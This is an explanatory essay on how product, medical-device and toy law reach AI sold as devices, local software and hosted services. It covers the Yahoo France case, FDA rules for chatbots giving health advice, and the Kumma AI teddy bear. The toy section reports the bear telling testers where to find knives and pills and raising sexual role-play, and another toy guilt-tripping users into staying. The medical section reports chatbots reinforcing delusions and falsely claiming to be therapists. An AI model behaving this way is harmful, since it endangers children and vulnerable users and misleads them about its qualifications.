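# Regulating AI as a physical product, as local software and as a cloud-hosted service

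## How product law reaches a device, and what changes when the software runs elsewhere

Product regulation sets out which goods people may sell in a state's territory, who is responsible for those goods, and what happens when one turns out to be dangerous. Legislators designed it for physical objects, which are shipped in containers, sold in shops and kept where the buyer puts them. Much of today's artificial intelligence (AI) instead runs on computers far from its users. When a person in France types a question, a computer in Virginia may work out the reply and send it back as text a few seconds later, without any physical goods for customs officers to inspect.

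Many people conclude that governments can regulate products, and software on a user's machine, but not services on the internet. Lawyers argued over this claim in the 1990s, when the service in question was a website or a discussion group, and much of what they said also applies to AI.

### Three forms of delivery

A physical product is a device that people buy, with or without software inside, such as a pocket translator with a speech model on its own chip. Local software is a program or model that runs on the user's machine without needing its maker's servers, such as a translation program that works on a laptop with no internet connection. When the program is an AI model, anyone who has the file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can run it. If the developer lets anyone download that file, the model is called open-weight.

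A hosted AI service runs on the provider's servers, so someone using a hosted translator, for example, receives translations but doesn't receive a copy of the software. Users reach the service over the internet through a web page, an app or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its answers.

In practice, the forms mix. Many "smart" devices amount to a microphone, a loudspeaker and a connection to somebody else's server, and a phone app that looks like local software often just provides access to a hosted service. One can tell them apart by asking what would still work if the maker's server shut down.

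From here on, "standalone" describes a tool that works without its maker's server. Three groups of specialists use the word differently, and a hosted service can be standalone in all three of their senses. In medical-device law, standalone software is software that counts as a medical device by itself, rather than as part of a scanner or a pump, and it may well run in a remote data centre. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies "stand-alone" to high-risk systems that are neither regulated products nor safety components of such products, such as a system that ranks job applicants. In the British debate on online safety, a standalone chatbot is one that talks with a single user and isn't part of a social network or a search engine, the two kinds of service for which Parliament chiefly wrote the Online Safety Act 2023.

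### A device on its way to the shop

Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes the pocket translator and a shop in Lyon wants to stock it. Most duties in EU product law are tied to placing on the market, which means first making a product available in the Union. Before then, the manufacturer must assess the translator against the safety and radio requirements that apply to it and compile a technical file with the design, risk analysis and test reports. For most consumer electronics, the manufacturer may do this alone. For riskier products, and for some radio requirements where the manufacturer has not followed the official standards, it must use a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated.

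The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the device. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the device meets the rules, though buyers often mistake it for a government seal of approval. It is useful in practice because an inspector who sees it can demand the file supporting that statement.

A French authority can do little to a company in Shenzhen, so EU law places duties on businesses in the Union. The importer, the business in the Union that brings the goods in, must check that the assessment took place, put its name and address on the product or its packaging, and keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. Under the market-surveillance regulation of 2019, many kinds of product, including radio equipment, may not go on sale unless a business in the Union is responsible for giving the authorities the documents. That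 business can be the importer or an authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the foreign maker appoints to answer to regulators for it. If there is neither, it can be the firm that warehouses and ships the goods.

Customs officers can hold a consignment at the border if the mark or the papers are missing, or if they suspect a serious risk. They then tell the market-surveillance authority, the body that polices goods on sale, which has four working days to ask for the hold to continue. If it doesn't ask, customs releases the goods. Officers open only a small share of what arrives, so some unsafe or non-compliant products get in.

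Inspectors therefore also visit shops and may order the device online under a cover identity. A laboratory takes the sample apart and measures it. A second laboratory can repeat the test on another unit from the same batch and expect the same result. If the translator's battery overheats, the authority can make the importer pull the stock from shops and recall units already sold, and it warns the other member states through Safety Gate, the Union's alert system. If the importer refuses, officials can seal its warehouse and collect a fine from its bank account. Even so, a recall never brings back every unit, because some buyers miss or ignore the notice.

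Each of these steps misses some products, but the sequence works tolerably well because each one gives the state another chance to get hold of the product or a person responsible for it.

Downloaded local software has no packaging and doesn't have to pass through an importer. But an inspector can still obtain a copy, keep it unchanged and take as long as needed to test it, so it is much more like the translator device than it first appears.

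### A prompt on its way to a server

The user in Lyon opens a hosted chatbot and asks it to translate a letter from a landlord. The browser encrypts the request and passes it to a French internet access provider, which forwards it towards the data centre in Virginia. There, the chatbot provider's software may add its own instructions or screen the text for forbidden requests. The model computes a reply, which travels back the same way.

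A law can require an assessment before the service opens to French users, just as it can for the device. But if the provider skips the assessment, nothing stops the service from opening. A conformity mark would be easy to display on the web page, but no one would check for it at a border. There is also no importer, because the internet access provider only carries packets it cannot read and does not stock the chatbot as an importer stocks goods.

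Lawyers noticed the missing customs step first. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, reported that American customs officials "have generally given up" on electronic material. The officials claimed authority over physical goods crossing the border, but no right to make anyone declare what came in by modem. The shop has a partial counterpart in Apple's and Google's app stores. A government can press them to remove a chatbot's app, but the same chatbot usually remains available at a web address.

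An inspector can test a cloud-hosted service by sending it prompts like any other user, but the responses are only a sample of its behaviour on that day. Some of the difficulty would be the same for an open-weight model on a laptop. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares systems built for one task with models that can do many. To evaluate a task-specific system, an evaluator holds back data with known correct answers, runs the system on it and counts the errors. The target is clear, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no single intended task, so evaluators fall back on broad tests of reasoning or language, and Wang and colleagues describe the link between such scores and performance on real work as often tenuous. Hosting adds to the difficulty because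 the provider can replace the model overnight or give different users different versions, and the laboratory has no unit to keep and test again the next month.

Recall, unlike the earlier steps, is easier for a hosted model than for a device. Users have no copy of the model, so there is nothing to collect, and the provider can withdraw it from all of them within minutes, which no maker of pocket translators can do. The provider can also log each prompt and answer, correct a fault for all users at once, close a single account, or refuse users who appear to be in a given country (geoblocking). The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

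A hosted service is thus easier to control than a physical product or local software, for anyone who can control the provider. The government best placed to do so is the host state, where the provider has its headquarters, staff or servers. Its decisions can reach users everywhere. In June 2026, for example, action by the United States took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. France can influence the chatbot in Virginia only as far as it can put pressure on the provider, or on somebody between the provider and the user.

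### What a state may order and what it can compel

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of the state's courts to hear a case against a particular defendant. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, which generally ends at the state's borders unless another state consents.

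A state can often apply its law to conduct abroad. Goldsmith (1998) argues in *Against Cyberanarchy* that a transaction may legitimately fall under the law of the place where it occurs, of every place that feels its significant effects, and of the places the regulated parties come from. In one of his examples, London reinsurers had agreed among themselves not to sell certain cover to American insurers. English law allowed this, but the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law because the refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, a study of financial surveillance, add market access to the established grounds on which states extend their law abroad. On any of these theories, France may make rules for a foreign chatbot that serves people in France.

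Tobago can pass a law that purports to bind the whole world, to use Goldsmith's example, but the law will reach only as far as Tobago can enforce it. To enforce its law, a state can act against people or assets in its own territory, win a judgment that a foreign court will carry out, or have a person extradited. The last two are of limited use across national borders. Countries have no general duty to enforce each other's judgments, and courts readily refuse those that offend local public policy. Extradition treaties normally require that the act be a crime in both countries, which rules out most cases where one state forbids what the other permits. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on whether the target has an office, employees or money in a bank in the state's territory. Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, has run into this limit with foreign websites that have not paid its fines.

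Regulation can therefore miss an AI system in two ways. In a classification gap, the law's definitions leave the system out, as when a statute covers goods or search engines and a chatbot is neither. In an enforcement gap, the rule applies but the regulator has no person, asset or object to act on. People tend to confuse the two in public debate, and an official who says the government "has no power" over a chatbot may mean either. The American customs officers of 1996 had both problems, since they claimed no right over data and had no practical way to examine it.

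A legislature can close a classification gap with an amendment, but an amendment alone cannot close an enforcement gap. It can try to create someone regulators can act against, as the importer rule does for goods. The obvious way to do this is to require providers to appoint an authorised representative. That requirement works on providers that want to stay in the market lawfully, but it has little effect on those that do not care, because customs cannot block a hosted service whose provider has appointed nobody.

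### Law and borders

Johnson and Post, both American lawyers, thought that the enforcement gap online would be permanent and that states should accept it. They argued that territorial law depends on four links between place and conduct: governments have power over the people within their borders; the effects of conduct fall mostly nearby; the people who feel those effects are the ones entitled to make the rules; and travellers who reach a border know that the rules are about to change. In their view, the internet breaks all four links. Brazilians can open a Belgian website as easily as a Brazilian one, so the Brazilian site affects them no more than the Belgian one does, and a user who clicks from one to the other sees no sign of a border.

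They expected border controls on data to fail in practice because there was too much traffic for officials to inspect, and a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. They also saw a problem of principle. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over a foreign gambling page because residents of the state could open it. If that is enough, Singapore and Iraq may regulate every American website, and every web page falls under all the world's laws at once.

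The proposed remedy was to treat cyberspace as a separate place, with law made by the people who run and use it. Except where vital local interests were at stake, states would defer to that law out of comity, the courtesy by which one nation gives effect to the acts of another.

This position combines two claims, that states cannot govern the network and that they should not. Goldsmith disputes both. On the second, he points out that every online exchange has people in physical places at both ends, and that states have long regulated harm that arrives from abroad by post, telephone or broadcast. Rules that affect people in other countries are an ordinary consequence of having many countries that trade with one another. Private rules can settle many matters among people who have agreed to them, but an outsider defamed by a chat-room member, or an author whose book somebody uploads there, never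 agreed to the chat room's rules.

Goldsmith begins his answer on feasibility by conceding that enforcement is weak. A state can act only against people and assets within its reach, so the ordinary website owner elsewhere has little to fear from Singapore, and in practice nobody faces every country's law at once. This invites the objection that providers can move out of reach. Goldsmith replies that a state can still regulate what remains within its territory. It can punish users, make local access providers screen traffic, set rules for the hardware and software that receive the material, or forbid banks and card companies to handle the payments. These measures won't stop everyone, but he asks only whether they make the activity difficult or expensive enough to reduce it to a level the state can accept.

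The dispute continued with Post's (2002) reply, *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*. Goldsmith and Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) gathered a decade of cases in which governments had imposed their will online. One concerns Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, six miles off the British coast, from which a business tried in 1999 to offer web hosting beyond the reach of any government. As Gannon retells it in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, the operators found that they still needed card companies to take customers' money and telephone and satellite companies to carry the data. Those companies had offices in ordinary countries and were subject to their laws.

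In *Enforcing Law Online*, a review of the book, Kerr (2007) agrees that the book refutes the idea that law never works online, but is unsure how many people still believed it by then. The harder question is when law works. Kerr says this depends on whom the law regulates, how much money and political support enforcement takes, how much compliance the law needs to achieve its goal, and which side is ahead in the technology at the time.

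How much compliance a rule needs may matter most for AI. A rule meant to keep most children away from an unsuitable chatbot can succeed even if a tenth of them get round it, but a rule meant to keep instructions for a weapon from everyone who might use them has failed if a handful of those people get them. Goldsmith's defence of imperfect regulation is convincing for the first kind of rule, but much less so for the second.

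### Yahoo in Paris

In April 2000 two French associations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students, sued the American internet company Yahoo in Paris. Users in France could view auctions of Nazi objects on yahoo.com, and French criminal law forbids displaying such objects. Yahoo answered that the site was for Americans, that its servers were in the United States, that the First Amendment to the US Constitution would block any enforcement there, and that it had no technical means of blocking only users in France.

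The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) treats separately the three kinds of jurisdiction that Yahoo's defence had combined. The court found that displaying the objects in France broke the French penal code, wherever the server stood. It could hear the case because Yahoo showed French-language advertisements to people who connected from France, and so knew that it was addressing them. Any difficulty in executing the order in America did not take away the court's competence to make it.

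Three experts consulted by the court estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70 per cent of users in France from their internet addresses. The rest included subscribers of the access provider AOL, whose addresses made them appear to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought that asking users whose location was unclear to declare their nationality would raise the success rate to nearly 90 per cent. The third, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, objected that people can lie and that some users regard the question as an invasion of privacy. Later accounts overstate how well the technology worked at the time. Rough Type's *The old-world internet*, quoting from Goldsmith and Wu, puts country-level accuracy above 99 per cent, but Kerr's summary of their book gives that figure as the best performance of later commercial services.

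The judge accepted filtering that would be 70 to 90 per cent effective, and added a point the experts had not been asked about. Auctioned objects have to be delivered, so Yahoo could refuse to allow delivery to French addresses. The company had three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

Early in 2001 Yahoo banned items that promote or glorify hateful groups from its auctions worldwide. Kerr, following Goldsmith and Wu, attributes this to the prospect that France would seize Yahoo's assets there, but Yahoo told the American courts that it had acted for independent reasons. The Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) records that France never imposed the penalty and that compliance stayed incomplete, since a lower court still found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and coins with swastikas on sale after the policy changed. The lower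 court had held that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the French orders in the United States. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's suit without settling that question. Six of the eleven judges voted to dismiss, three because they thought the dispute was not yet ripe for decision and three because they thought an American court had no jurisdiction over the French associations.

The episode supports Goldsmith on feasibility, though less clearly than his side tends to suggest, because Yahoo had a subsidiary in Paris. Goldsmith himself wrote in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth* that France could have done nothing directly against a company with no presence there, and would have had to turn to French users, access providers and payment firms.

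Johnson and Post were still right to worry about spillover. The court had asked for a filter on users in France, but the result was a worldwide rule. Something similar had happened in December 1995, when Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany, over pornographic discussion groups. The company could not block the groups for Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. Goldsmith expected better filters to solve this problem, and geoblocking is now routine, but a provider may still decide that a single policy for all countries is easier.

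The delivery address is the part of the Paris order that is hardest to apply to AI. It gave the judge a second way to catch users the filter had missed, at the point where a physical object would enter France. A hosted model delivers a translated letter or a piece of advice on the screen, so if the provider's filter mistakes a user in Lyon for one in Virginia, there is no later shipment to stop.

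## Medical AI: authorised devices and general chatbots that give health advice

Medical-device law is one of the stricter branches of product law and has covered software for decades, but it does not cover many of the programs that people ask about their health.

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes has high blood sugar three mornings in a row and wonders whether to inject more insulin tonight. He might ask UpDoc, a prescription program that advises patients on their insulin by voice or text, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Either could tell him to add two units. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to clear UpDoc before it could go on sale, but the chatbot didn't need clearance.

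The law's definition of a medical device leaves ChatGPT outside the rules that apply to authorised devices, so this is a classification gap. Distance doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its headquarters in San Francisco, where American inspectors and courts can easily reach the company.

### What the maker intends

American law defines a device by its intended use. An article is a device if, among other things, it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention. When a program meets this definition by itself, regulators call it software as a medical device.

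The relevant intention is the maker's, which the FDA infers mainly from labels, advertisements and other claims. Its regulations also let it draw conclusions from a product's design and how the maker sells it. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, the maker of an app that records sleep, work and exercise may claim that this can, as part of a healthy lifestyle, help people live well with anxiety. If the maker claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer covers it, even if the code is the same.

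The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation uses a similar test called "intended purpose", which means the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. The preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

The test has a practical justification, since a regulator can hardly evaluate a product without knowing which patients it is for and which mistakes would hurt them. Makers of general chatbots sell them for writing letters, fixing code and many other tasks, and may disclaim medical use altogether. In November 2025 Law360, a legal news service, reported that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its products for advice that requires a professional licence, including medical advice. People still ask chatbots for medical advice, and Stanford HAI, a university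 institute for AI research, notes that many people use general-purpose models for mental health support, although the models were not designed for it.

### UpDoc's route through the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and FDA (2025), the clearance letter for UpDoc, places the program in the middle one, class II. The letter lists it under the regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". Despite the regulation's name, the FDA has long classified drug-dose calculators under it.

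UpDoc took the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. The FDA received its application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December. Under 510(k), the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and if the technology differs, the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. This often takes less clinical evidence than people expect of a medical authorisation. A new kind of device with no suitable existing device to compare it with goes through a separate process called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

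The FDA cleared UpDoc for a narrow use. According to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is for adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and its insulin instructions follow a treatment plan specified by a healthcare provider. It does not diagnose patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. On that account, the language model handles the conversation, while fixed rules that a reviewer can check set the dose.

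It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI, meaning AI that composes text or images. The company describes UpDoc as the first cleared device of its kind to use patient-facing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the FDA considers that it authorised only the dosing rules, not the conversation with the patient.

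Software changes after sale, and a maker would normally have to apply again before making a significant change to a cleared device. UpDoc's application therefore included a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker lists the modifications it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works less well when a device maker builds on another company's language model, because that company can update the model on its own schedule.

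If UpDoc began to give wrong doses, its maker could recall it by repairing the software, because a recall in American device law can include correcting a product where it is. If a maker corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. Most device recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one when a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

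### European patients and foreign servers

Under the European Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, so a notified body must assess it. Software that recommends insulin doses would probably be in a higher class, since a wrong dose can put a patient in hospital. A manufacturer outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative.

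Under Article 6 of the Regulation, a device offered online to a person in the Union must comply with the Regulation, wherever the seller is. The same applies to a device that is never placed on the European market but that a business uses to provide a diagnostic or therapeutic service to someone in the Union, whether for payment or free of charge. For example, if a clinic in Boston receives a photograph of a mole from a patient in Lyon, runs it through a diagnostic model on its own server and emails back the result, the model must meet European requirements even though the patient never receives the software. An authority can ask the clinic for the declaration of conformity, and a member state can order an online provider to stop on public health grounds.

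European law thus explicitly covers medical AI hosted abroad. If the Boston clinic ignored the order, France might be unable to enforce it, since the clinic may have no assets there to seize. A general chatbot with no medical purpose, by contrast, falls outside Article 6 wherever its server is, because both parts of the article apply to "a device" and such a chatbot is not one.

### The guidance of January 2026

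On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that describe which products fall under medical device law. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA issued both without asking for public comment, which it calls unusual for changes of this size.

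The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers programs that advise medical professionals. In 2016 Congress excluded some of these programs from the definition of a medical device, provided that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. In 2022 the FDA read this exemption narrowly, and a program that recommended a single treatment rather than a list of options generally fell outside it. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

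The wellness guidance loosens FDA policy on wearable sensors. A wristband may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without FDA review if the maker offers the figure solely for wellness and the product doesn't guide treatment. It may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revisions changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls them a significant shift, together with the FDA's withdrawal a day later of a 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at another firm, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened its wellness exemption but had not changed how it regulates AI in medical devices.

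The two documents matter less for general chatbots than one might expect. The decision-support exemption covers advice to professionals, not patients. The wellness policy excludes any product whose functions include references to specific diseases or guidance meant to direct treatment, and ChatGPT routinely gives such answers. But a product outside that policy is a device only if it meets the statutory definition, and a maker that claims no medical purpose has a good argument that its product does not.

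That argument weakens when a general AI company starts selling a health product. In *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, McCarty (January 2026) wrote that generative AI had so far largely escaped FDA regulation, but that OpenAI's new health product was moving closer to it.

### Mental health

The FDA had asked outside experts a related question two months earlier. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting of 6 November 2025 by excluding broadly available AI tools and limiting discussion to products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness. At that time the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

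Officials asked the members to consider an imaginary therapy program, built on a language model, that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. The members thought it could shorten waits and reach people who now get no care, but feared it might miss a hint of self-harm, invent advice or behave differently after an update. They wanted trials with a tougher comparison than a waiting list, and close monitoring once the product was in use.

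The members grew more cautious as the FDA loosened the conditions. They thought over-the-counter sale might be acceptable for mild depression in people who already had a diagnosis, if the evidence was strong. A program that diagnosed and treated depression without a clinician seemed much riskier to them, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and recognise suicidal patients. They were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by children and adolescents.

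Several speakers at the public hearing insisted on discussing general chatbots. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and a colleague presented evidence that such models can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm, and said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected to the distinction between wellness and treatment because a vulnerable user can go from a mild problem to a crisis within the same app. By contrast, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools.

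### How the FDA might test generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The FDA's accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October.

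*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) would rate a function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from offering information to acting with no supervision. The other measures what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics ranks advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice on adjusting insulin high, although both are only words on a screen. An instruction from a device would still count as an instruction if it included "talk to your doctor", but the same disclaimer can help keep a general chatbot from counting as a device.

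The FDA is also considering whether to examine generative devices somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. A maker would first put the finished product that patients use, "and not the foundation model standing alone", through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for instance with actors playing patients or by running the device in a clinic without showing its answers to staff.

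The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has an interest in cheaper approvals for its clients, is enthusiastic and argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model that will soon change. But Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had told the advisory committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Lenz doubts that the agency would make this trade, having seen it hesitate over similar ones, and thinks the monitoring might need new legal powers.

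### What people do with a chatbot's advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested how well people fare with AI tools that nobody reviews. They ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain, using ten scenarios written by doctors, each describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever method they normally would, such as a search engine.

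The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important symptoms, and they did not always use a model's suggestion when it named the right condition.

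These models date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date. The participants were also only acting as patients, and might have tried harder if they had been ill themselves. The gap between the two sets of results is still a reason to distrust exam scores as evidence that a chatbot is safe for patients, and it supports the FDA's interest in testing finished products with people.

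A chatbot built for treatment has done better. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the advisory committee about Therabot, which his team trained on dialogues written by experts. In its randomised trial, published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder were assigned to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among the Therabot users who had them. That is a large effect, but it is easier to outperform a waiting list than another treatment. Staff also read every message and stepped in when needed, whereas few people who confide in a general chatbot have anyone monitoring the conversation.

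### Should a general chatbot count as a device?

Business groups want the definition of a device kept narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to extend the term to tools outside the statute, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products. Another argument for a narrow definition is that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would otherwise have to prove it safe for every disease or make it refuse every medical question. Refusal would send people back to search engines, and the control group in Bean and colleagues' study did not do well either.

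Critics answer that the maker's stated purpose no longer matches how people use the product. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, draw on research into everyday chatbot use to argue that such use complicates the notion of intended use. Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using one for mental health. The patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not they are marketed for health.

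The present rule also encourages companies to be vague about what their products are for. A company that builds a product for a named disease takes on testing, reporting and the risk of refusal, all of which it could avoid by not naming a disease, even if it had far more users. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

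The critics are right about how people use chatbots, but that doesn't make device law the remedy. Regulators test a device against its intended purpose, and declaring ChatGPT a device would not give it one. Narrower duties look more workable, such as forbidding a chatbot to pose as a licensed therapist or requiring it to respond safely to a suicidal user. Some American states have already restricted the use of chatbots for mental healthcare, and in August 2025 the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into companies that market them for that use. People who say a chatbot harmed them can also sue for compensation.

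Congress could write such duties into federal law or widen the definition of a device, and OpenAI could not ignore either change. The law would also cover a chatbot company in Hangzhou with no presence in America, but the FDA would have trouble enforcing it against that company.

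## AI toys: a physical product whose model runs on a distant server

General chatbots may fall outside medical-device law, but a teddy bear is clearly a toy. In November 2025 an American consumer group reported on a bear whose conversation came from a language model on a distant server. Its most alarming faults were in what it said, which toy inspectors had little experience of judging.

### What the bear said

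Kumma is a toy bear that FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold on its own website for $99 and shipped from China. A small box inside the bear holds the battery, microphone and speaker and connects to the internet. By default, the replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the owner could choose another company's model on a web page.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund's annual toy-safety report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought Kumma and three other AI toys: Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name; and Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test.

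In short exchanges, all three working toys tended to deflect questions about sex, drugs and violence. But on its default setting, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to ask an adult. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match and added that matches are for grown-ups.

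Kumma did much worse in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear, running GPT-4o, listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children, both unprompted. The other two toys kept to their limits more reliably, though Miko 3 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving and told one it would be "very sad" if they left.

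Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these tests have limits. A young child is unlikely to ask about kink, and the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the published replies are only a sample of the possible ones. But a parent who buys a bear for a four-year-old probably doesn't expect it to give such answers to anyone.

### The model provider acts first

PIRG published its report on 13 November. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. The next day, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer for violating its policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy had by then paused sales of all its products. FoloToy announced a halt to sales and a safety audit, although some news reports called this a recall.

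OpenAI thus acted within about a day, under its own terms of use. Three months later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American agency responsible for toy safety, said it had no authority over harmful conversation with AI toys.

FoloToy said in a statement on 25 November that it had begun restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review" (Must Share News, *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*). Two days later, the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale at the old price. Harding (2025) reports in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that PIRG had tested the bear again by 12 December and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches.

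It is hard to tell which model produced the improvement. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quotes the words "powered by GPT-4o" from the same site, and Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the options for owners included two versions of the newer GPT-5.1.

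The confusion continued into the following year. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes a later PIRG investigation in which FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1 and OpenAI still said it had revoked the company's access. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened an account under another name. Landymore also suggests it may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which OpenAI could not have switched off.

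A new developer account would have been easy to get. PIRG's testers applied for developer access to the models of five companies, and only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. The testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as running on them.

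A model provider can therefore act faster than any regulator once it knows about a bad toy, but it may not know which toys use its model. When Harding asked OpenAI about a talking rabbit from Alilo, a Shenzhen company that advertised GPT-4o mini, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from the company's domain.

### What a laboratory can test

American toy law sets limits that a laboratory can measure. A children's toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead and at most 0.1 per cent of any of eight phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic. Inspectors can also check whether small parts come off, the battery overheats, the radio transmitter stays within its limits and the label carries the right warnings. These properties change little between the factory and the child's home.

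Murray and colleagues report that the CPSC issued 498 notices of violation for toys in the first half of 2025, including 65 for too much lead and 48 for phthalates. It recommended seizing the shipment in nearly two-thirds of the cases. Other toys went unchecked among the roughly four million low-value parcels that entered the United States each day in 2025.

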